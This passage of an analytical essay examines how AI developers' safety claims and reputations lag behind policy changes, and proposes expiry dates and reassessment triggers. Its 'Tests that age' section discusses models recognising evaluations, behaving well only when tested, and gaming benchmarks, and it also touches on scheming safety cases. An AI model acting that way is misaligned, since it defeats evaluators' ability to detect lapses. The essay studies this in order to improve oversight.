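We know about that failure largely because Anthropic reported it. A developer that looks for its own mistakes and publishes them will seem worse for a while than one that does neither. Mowshowitz had doubted that the Risk Reports would be worth much, but after the August edition he wrote that he had been wrong, because it disclosed alarming things the company could have kept to itself.

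Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors and fraud. If she is right, the company never earned a broad reputation for safety, and only its narrower reputation for safety against catastrophes could have outlived the facts behind it.

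### A trillion-dollar company

The incentives have changed more visibly. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

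It is unclear whether a stock market listing makes a company more or less careful. According to the economics of reputation, a company with a famous name has more to lose from a disaster, provided that failures show up soon enough for investors to care. But a pause costs shareholders money immediately and mostly benefits people who own no shares. Critics quoted by McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to safety. Anthropic told Nolan that it remains committed to showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. In its prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

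The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include people who rarely agree about AI, among them safety researchers, defenders of open-source models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

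The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The organizers' main example is the February policy, but Anthropic announced that policy in a long public post where it listed its own disappointments, so "quietly" fits the 2024 footnote much better. The breadth of the coalition is some evidence that the company's reputation among experts had fallen, though the signatures don't show how many experts declined to sign or what the signatories thought a year earlier.

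### The six-week delay

Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that complicates the critics' account. The company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, so it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if necessary.

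This was separate from the company's release decisions, though some news reports described it as a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

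Anthropic paused training because its safeguards weren't ready, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause in that situation. In April Mowshowitz had said that if the company ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice, he would admit he had been wrong about it. Whether six weeks meets that test is a matter of judgement. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

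The more likely a careless developer is to announce a delay too, the less this one should reassure the shop's manager. Suppose she thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful developer would announce such a delay 50% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. The announcement should then raise her confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 83%. But if the developer gives up little by delaying, perhaps because its computers would have been busy with other work anyway, a careless one might announce a delay 40% of the time, and her confidence should rise only to 56%.

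Outsiders can't yet tell which case they are in. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its usual cycle. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a related complaint about an earlier temporary slowdown. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

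His complaint points to what a commitment adds to good conduct. A commitment gives outsiders a rule for predicting the company's next decision and a stated standard for checking this one. The delay provides neither, though it is evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's present leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Mowshowitz argued in April that a stand a company takes now deserves more trust than a promise to take one later, and on that view the delay deserves more trust than the commitment it resembles.

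The Roadmap has also produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It declared this goal met in October, almost three months early. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

### OpenAI's changing structure and staff

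OpenAI's structure has changed more than Anthropic's. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. People can no longer cite the cap as a reason to trust OpenAI, but they can still cite the nonprofit's control.

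OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It described the work as a four-year effort but disbanded the team after ten months, when both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the research to other groups, but it no longer had the dedicated team that people had taken as a sign of its commitment.

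OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger and said other policies would cover it. It also added a provision, much like Anthropic's, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its requirements, but it is easy to meet if the other developer's safeguards are weak enough.

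In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job.

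An outsider can't settle who is right. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from people with good intentions. But the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Customers hear few warnings from inside a developer and tend to take that silence as a good sign. If employees have become afraid to speak, customers have less reason to be reassured by it.

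### Google DeepMind's late paperwork

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The company has been more openly tentative than Anthropic was in 2023. In the February 2025 revision, it said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so readers had less reason to feel let down if it didn't adopt them.

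Google's main dispute with its critics has been over timing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, until 16 April, and critics said the card lacked detail. Google later published a fuller technical report. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before.

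The word "experimental" affected what Google's rules required it to publish and when, but it made little difference to people using the model. However good the testing was, for three weeks they had almost nothing to rely on except Google's reputation.

Allowances for competitors also make the three companies' promises depend on one another. If one company lowers its safeguards because a second has weak ones, a third may treat that as a reason to lower its own. Each could follow its own policy while overall protection fell. Williams and Freund worry about a milder version, in which other companies cite Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their commitments but don't adopt its new reports. The manager at the shop would therefore need to keep track of the policies of companies she has never bought from.

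### Can anyone measure the lag?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has an outside panel grade developers for its AI Safety Index. These are the overall grades from the first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

All three companies' grades held steady or rose with each edition, in a year when OpenAI loosened its framework and lifted the cap on investors' returns, and Google released a major model without its documentation. Other explanations for this are at least as good as a reputation lagging behind the facts. The institute changed its set of indicators between editions, and companies could earn credit by publishing more. The grades also record what a few experts thought after studying the evidence, whereas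 lag concerns people who haven't. All three editions came out before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, so they can't show how anyone responded to that.

Most opinion polls are about AI in general, including the survey that found record mistrust in the summer of 2026. Even in a poll about one company, the effect of a policy change would be hard to detect. If 5% of the public heard about version 3.0 and all of them went from trusting Anthropic to distrusting it, two polls of 1,000 people, one before the change and one after, should differ by about five points. But chance often produces a difference of up to four points.

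Share prices are no better as a guide to safety. By Nolan's account, Anthropic's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to nearer $1 trillion nine days later. But investors are mainly judging future profits, and some may prefer a company that hasn't promised to stop.

The reactions to version 3.0 are probably the best evidence, and they seem at first to show hardly any lag. News coverage immediately described the change as a retreat from Anthropic's promises. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, reported that the company had dialled back its safety commitments. GovAI's researchers had published their analysis and updated it by 17 March. For people who follow the company closely, the delay was days or weeks.

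But the lag may have begun before February. Anthropic had already substantially weakened its unconditional 2023 promise in October 2024, when it widened the exception. Many close observers seem to have kept treating the promise as binding until the company told them otherwise 16 months later. The length of the lag therefore depends on how people learned of the change. An announcement with a press release ended it almost immediately, while a public footnote did little to end it for more than a year, even among readers who cared a great deal.

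There is less evidence about everyone else. The organizers of the November protest evidently believed that Anthropic's reputation for safety still mattered to investors and the public nine months after version 3.0. They may well be right, but nobody appears to have measured it. A useful study would ask the same customers every few months what they think a developer has promised, then compare their answers with the current policy. Anthropic lists four further versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so even a customer who had read version 3.0 closely could be out of date by the summer.

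### Laws that point to a company's own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice also rely on frameworks that developers write themselves. Williams and Freund say all three build on developers' voluntary frameworks.

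Such a law makes a developer's promise harder to break, since the state can fine a company that ignores its own framework, but it does much less to stop the developer from changing the promise. Under SB 53, a company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A legislator who voted for the bill in September 2025 might have cited Anthropic's pause rule as good practice. By the following March the rule was gone, though the statute hadn't changed.

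Even that legislator would have been looking at the wrong document, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The state was not enforcing the better-known policy. Someone who hears that the law now requires AI companies to follow their safety frameworks could easily assume that it covers that policy.

There are good reasons to let companies revise these documents. In 2023 Anthropic predicted that any attempt to define all the later levels at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and it was right. A statute that froze that year's thresholds would now require tests that are no longer very informative. The duty to publish changes also helps outsiders keep up, if they read them. A legislature could keep most of this flexibility by letting companies strengthen their frameworks freely and requiring a regulator's approval to weaken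 them. However, strengthening and weakening are not always easy to tell apart, and version 3.0 did some of each.

Amodei now wants legislation to go further. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development, and Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause in training is warranted. A company could not remove such a pause rule by revising its own policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but believes domestic rules would buy too little time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

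## Setting dates and triggers for reassessment

The issuer of a safety claim can keep it from going stale by setting an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the claim until someone renews it, or by listing events that trigger a reassessment. Osprey's January claim had no expiry date and no listed triggers. An expiry date works even if nobody has noticed a change, but it may come months too late or make people recheck a claim that still holds. A trigger can prompt a review on the day of the change, but only if someone sees the event and recognizes what it means.

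### Website certificates and the 47-day limit

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust to issue such certificates. The certificate shows only that whoever holds a particular cryptographic key controlled that domain name when the authority checked. It doesn't show that the owner is honest, and fraudsters easily get certificates for their own domains.

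A website's TLS certificate can remain valid after control of the site changes. If a company sells its domain name or leaves its hosting provider, the company or its former provider may still hold a valid certificate and key. In *Stale TLS Certificates* (2023), Ma and colleagues found that changes like these let outsiders impersonate more than 15,000 additional domains a day. They estimated that cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 90 would reduce this exposure by 75%.

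In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to shorten certificate lifetimes in steps. The rules also limit how old a certificate authority's check of a domain can be when it issues a certificate.

| Certificates issued | Maximum life | Maximum age of the domain check at issue | Oldest check a valid certificate can rest on |
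|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Under the old rules, a browser could accept a certificate based on a check more than two years old. Apple, which proposed the change, argued that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age. An authority can cancel a certificate early, but the cancellation often doesn't reach browsers, whereas every browser can read an expiry date. Short certificate lifetimes also help the whole industry switch quickly when an algorithm proves weak, as SHA-1 did.

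The same arguments were made in 2019, when most certificate authorities voted against a limit of about a year. Apple imposed one anyway in 2020 by making Safari reject new certificates with longer lives. By 2025 many more websites had automated their renewals. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that opened to the public in 2015, issues free 90-day certificates through software that proves control of the domain and installs the replacement without human help. A company with 1,000 certificates that each take an hour to renew by hand would need 1,000 hours a year for annual renewal. A 47-day limit roughly requires monthly renewal, which would take 12,000 hours, or the full-time work of six or seven people. Automation would remove almost all of that work.

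Expiry dates can also cause failures. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2. The network was no less secure than the day before, but the software had no way to distinguish an expired certificate from a real security problem.

Very short expiry periods work for certificates because the underlying check takes little effort and gives a clear yes or no. Few AI safety claims can be checked so easily or so clearly. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, and the case was meant to cover successor models for only four months.

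### When a patch voids the approval

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt or sign data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner approve it. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use approved modules. An approval normally expires after five years. It also covers only one exact version of the module, so any change to the module triggers reassessment.

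This causes trouble when a vendor fixes a security flaw in the module's code, because the fixed version lacks approval until the vendor has taken it through the process again. An agency may then have to choose between an approved module with a known flaw and a repaired one without approval. The programme officially treats unapproved encryption as providing no protection, so the rules favour the flawed version.

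In 2013, a user of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, discovered that one of the random-number generators in its approved module didn't work at all, although it had passed the required tests. The developers decided not to repair it, partly because changing an approved module was so expensive, and set about removing it instead. The flaw did no harm because nobody had been using the generator, which cryptographers already suspected of containing a backdoor. But the same costs apply to fixing a flaw in code that people depend on.

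It is hard to say how often vendors delay patches for this reason, because they have little incentive to disclose it. But officials have taken the problem seriously enough to soften the rules. The approval programme has a faster route for fixes to publicly catalogued flaws, and in January 2025 FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for federal use, issued a policy that lets providers run patched updates of an approved module before the new version is approved.

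The original design is flawed because any change triggers the same expensive response, even one that makes the product safer. A better rule would let a vendor ship an urgent repair at once and finish the reassessment afterwards. This also has risks, since a patch can introduce new faults, as the earlier cases show. But while an agency waits for the reassessment, it relies on a module that attackers may already know how to break.

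### How long a lapse stays hidden

Suppose an evaluator repeats a test every T months, and the test catches a lapsed claim with probability s each time. A lapse is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 months later on average. If each test has an independent chance s of catching the lapse, it takes 1/s tests on average, and every test after the first adds T months. The average time a lapse stays undetected is therefore

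T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With a test every six months that catches 80% of lapses, a lapse stays hidden for 4.5 months on average. If the test catches only 40%, the average is 12 months. Running the weaker test every three months would cut the average to six months, which is still longer than with the better test run half as often.

Anthropic made this trade in October 2024, when it changed its policy to require a full round of dangerous-capability tests every six months instead of every three. One earlier round had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation techniques, and some tests had still lacked basic ones, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic said that the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. By the formula, if the rushed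 tests caught 40% of lapses, the new ones must catch more than two-thirds to shorten the average lag. Anthropic has not published a catch rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

The formula assumes that a lapse missed in January has a fresh chance of being caught in July, which is often untrue. A test may catch 40% of lapses because it covers 40% of the ways a model can go wrong, so it will miss the same 60% every time.

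| Number of tests since the lapse | Still undetected, if each test has an independent 40% chance | Still undetected, if the test is blind to 60% of lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 60% |

In the right-hand column the average time to detection is infinite, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

### Tests that age

As models improve, a test that was once useful can become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test for a dangerous ability always gives a warning, as with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, so evaluators have to fall back on judgement.

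In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which its policy then defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To rely less on that judgement, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

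If a filter blocks all 500 jailbreaks on a list, that test of safeguards is saturated. The developer may have fixed the weaknesses behind the jailbreaks or only trained the filter on the list. Repeating the test next month will produce another perfect score but almost no information about whether the filter would stop a fraudster using a newer jailbreak.

Models can also recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now old, but Anthropic still listed the problem among the limits in its August Risk Report.

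A model's ability to recognize a test does no harm if it behaves the same way regardless. But suppose a test catches 80% of lapses when the model doesn't recognize it. If the model recognizes the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the catch rate falls to 40%, and the average lag before a six-monthly test catches a lapse rises from 4.5 months to 12. If the model recognizes the test every time, the test never catches the lapse. Training can have a similar effect. Cotra notes that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them.

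The obvious remedy is to change the tests along with the models. An evaluator can write new questions, use transcripts that closely resemble real work, or plant known faults to estimate s. These take more work than rerunning an old script and make scores harder to compare over time. A partial solution is to keep a small fixed set of questions for comparison and replace the rest.

### Writing triggers into a safety case

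In older industries such as nuclear power and rail, a safety case could stay largely unchanged until the next design change or certification cycle. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why this works poorly for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes after release. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to measure against, so they have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Suppliers add to the problem by making updates without announcing them.

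Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim in a safety case to its supporting evidence, and that evidence to live measurements, so that a change in a measurement shows which claims need review. They also propose a registry that would keep every approved version, so an auditor could trace what changed.

Osprey's developer and the shop could have done a simple version of this in January with a single page:

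| What must stay true | Trigger | Who would notice first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build is the one tested | Any new build | Developer | Rerun the January test before the shop switches |
| The model can't reach customer accounts | A new tool or permission | Shop | Keep the tool off until someone tests the model with it |
| Attackers use methods known in January | A new jailbreak that works on similar models | Security researchers or fraudsters | Test within a week, with refunds limited meanwhile |
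| The test still finds faults | It misses faults planted on purpose | Developer | Replace the test |
| None of the above has failed unnoticed | 15 July arrives | Anyone with a calendar | The claim expires until someone renews it |

The first two triggers would have fired in March and June. The third is much less reliable because it depends on someone telling the shop about a method that fraudsters would rather keep secret. The last row covers some of what the others miss.

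The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the combination helps. Suppose triggers catch 70% of lapses within half a month, and a six-monthly test, which finds 80% of the remaining lapses each time, eventually catches the rest. The average lag is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4.5, or 1.7 months, compared with 4.5 for the test alone. With triggers alone, 30% of lapses would never be found. The real lag is probably longer than 1.7 months, since a lapse that sets off no trigger may also be hard to find in a test.

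Google DeepMind's published safety case included little about dates or triggers for reassessment. The company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did describe an alert threshold, set below the level of ability that the company considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a case is valid and why, and that the case include an argument stating what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

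A reassessment trigger depends on a theory of how the system could cause harm. The DeepMind case assumed that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. If that is right, a developer can monitor those two abilities and reopen the case when either approaches the level required. The reviewers doubted that assumption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents happened without stealth, through access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. They were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same unnoticed, but they suggest adding a trigger for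 new access as well as new abilities.

Some safety engineers think the problem begins earlier. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and that birdstrike tests are only one part of the argument. Aerospace engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They call a case "shelf-ware" if nobody opens it again after approval.

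On this view, a list of triggers helps, but someone who knows how the system was built has to be responsible for it and keep adding to it. Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety cases into rigid standards. Experience with FIPS 140 supports this warning, although a safety case with no fixed dates for reassessment is easy to neglect.

### What the rules now require

Developers of the most advanced models already have some duties to reassess. The most detailed are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for AI. A developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which amount to validity conditions.

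Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People are using it differently or have built it into different systems.
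- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Something has undermined the earlier tests, or evaluators have developed materially better ones.

This list covers nearly everything that went wrong with Osprey. It includes incidents at other companies, which matters because Anthropic found its own test breakouts only after OpenAI had disclosed one. An outdated test is also enough on its own to trigger a review. When a developer's own change to a model triggers an update, the developer must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. This resembles FIPS 140, but the rule applies only to changes that undermine the safety argument, so a simple security fix should be exempt.

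The code also requires a developer to send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip this if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the "similarly safe or safer" rule covers every risk, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, its tools and access) haven't changed since the last report. The last exception is a weak point because attackers can improve while a model stays the same, and the developer then has no deadline and must notice the problem by itself.

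California's SB 53 ties reassessment more closely to releases. A large developer must publish a report, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment, when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The developer writes its own criteria for what counts as substantial. It must review its safety framework at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But no provision requires a developer to reopen the report on an unchanged model because its tests are old.

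Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date so that staff could check a report thoroughly without incorporating last-minute changes. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed in public.

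| | Fixed schedule | Events that require an update | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Anything that materially undermines the safety argument | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| SB 53 | Yearly framework review; internal-use summary every three months or as the developer chooses | A new or substantially modified model; a material change to the framework | The public; the state for internal-use summaries |
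| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | The public, with redactions |

Anthropic's triggers cover only stronger models, not failed safeguards. Under its policy, the company will generally report those failures in the next Risk Report. If a safeguard fails the day after a coverage date, the current report can come out a month later without mentioning it, and the next may follow six months after that, so readers could wait about seven months. For example, the lapse in filtering contractors' chats ended in April 2026, but Anthropic disclosed it only in August, as The Next Web reported. The schedule did make the failure public, which most companies' policies would not have done, but a trigger for failed safeguards could have done so in the spring.

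Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), its August report covered models as of 15 July and was out by 14 August. The report therefore just met the 30-day limit, and the next is due by mid-February. SB 53 has been in force since January.

The European rules became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These penalties apply to breaches of the AI Act, not of the code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI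 Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

It is too early to know how well the triggers work. Most depend on what the developer considers "material". *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and that they don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Incident rules also have gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this summer's incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

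### The complaint about duplicate work

While experts were drafting the European code, Microsoft objected to reporting every six months. The second draft called for assessments at that interval of whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* says that six-monthly reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers into producing "redundant documentation". Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)). Microsoft wanted developers to update their reports when a model's risk profile shifted in a major way, rather than on fixed dates.

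Twelve European digital associations similarly complained that the third draft's reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) said the final text was simpler than earlier drafts but still too bureaucratic, with broad and vaguely worded duties to check for risks.

Anthropic's experience with three-month testing partly supports the complaint, since the tight schedule reduced the quality of its tests. The formula also shows that a developer gains little by repeating a test that can't detect the likely lapses. Microsoft is right to call a six-monthly report redundant if it only repeats last year's tests under a new date.

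The final code partly addresses the objection. It does not require developers to duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate", and its exceptions remove the deadline for many models. A developer whose old evidence still holds can say so briefly, list what has changed and spend its effort on the rest.

A deeper problem with Microsoft's alternative is that someone has to assess a model to find out that its risk profile has shifted, so a duty to assess it only after a shift may never take effect. Anthropic's unfiltered chats, for instance, caused no visible harm that might have prompted a review. Regulators are also poorly placed to notice a shift themselves, and without scheduled reports they would see even less. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have limited visibility into how developers monitor and respond to biological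 risks, which makes it harder to judge whether safeguards still work after release.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Microsoft plainly had an interest in lighter duties, but we can't judge from that whether a given report is useful. A regulator could find out by counting how many six-monthly updates change a conclusion or reveal something that no trigger had caught. If hardly any updates did so after a few years, the regulator could lengthen the interval between them.

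### Is it too early for audits?

All these arrangements assume that a developer has made a claim precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that developers have made such claims about the risk of people losing control of AI. She argues that talk of verifying claims and auditing compliance puts "the cart before the horse" because companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or disprove, no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

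If she is right, a review prompted by a date or trigger may not settle how large the risk is. A developer could republish "the risk is low" every six months without any result clearly contradicting it. Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company has followed its own procedures. By design, that review doesn't assess outcomes, so the company could pass even if it had badly misjudged the danger.

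Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risk, testing them in varied ways and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could help set standards. Readers could also judge the quality of an evaluator's work, which is hard when it publishes only a verdict.

Her argument seems right about broad claims but less persuasive about narrow ones. Anyone with the right access can check whether a filter was running on a certain day or whether a test environment had an internet connection, and claims of both kinds failed in 2026 while people relied on them. Writing down validity conditions may also help produce the precision she finds missing, because a developer has to decide what it means by "low risk" before it can state what would make that untrue.

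Publishing evidence can make it less useful for reassessment, however. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Readers can form their own view of the findings, as Cotra intended, but they can't rerun the same analysis on next year's models. If METR published everything, they could, but developers might then train on the material, deliberately or by accident, making the test less likely to catch a lapse. An evaluator could reduce this risk by sharing the full test with a few other evaluators and publishing it only after replacing it.

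## Withdrawing a safety claim

A reassessment does little good if people keep relying on a claim that has failed it. For reliance to end, someone has to detect the problem, someone with authority has to act, and the people relying on the claim have to hear about it and change what they do. If each of these four steps takes three months, people rely on the failed claim for a year. Losses along the way also compound, so if a company reaches 85% of its customers, 85% of those believe the warning, and 85% of those act on it, only 61% stop using the product.

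### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of propellant that burns to produce gas. In some inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, the propellant burned too fast, so the canister burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car.

| Date | What had happened | Time since the 2004 rupture |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | An inflator ruptures in a Honda Accord in Alabama | – |
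| November 2008 | Honda recalls 3,940 US cars | 4½ years |
| May 2015 | Takata admits a defect in 33.8 million US inflators | 11 years |
| January 2021 | Carmakers have repaired or accounted for about 50 million of 67 million recalled inflators | Nearly 17 years |
| February 2026 | About 225,000 vehicles from one carmaker, FCA, remain unrepaired | Nearly 22 years |

Detection was slow because Takata treated each early rupture as a one-off. An inflator had already burst in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003, and Takata blamed an overload of propellant, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Honda said Takata had assured it that the Alabama case was an anomaly. Takata received photographs of the Alabama inflator in 2005 but did no physical tests, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015).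 Three more inflators ruptured in the first half of 2007. Takata gave Honda a theory of the cause that September, and Honda issued its first recall 14 months later.

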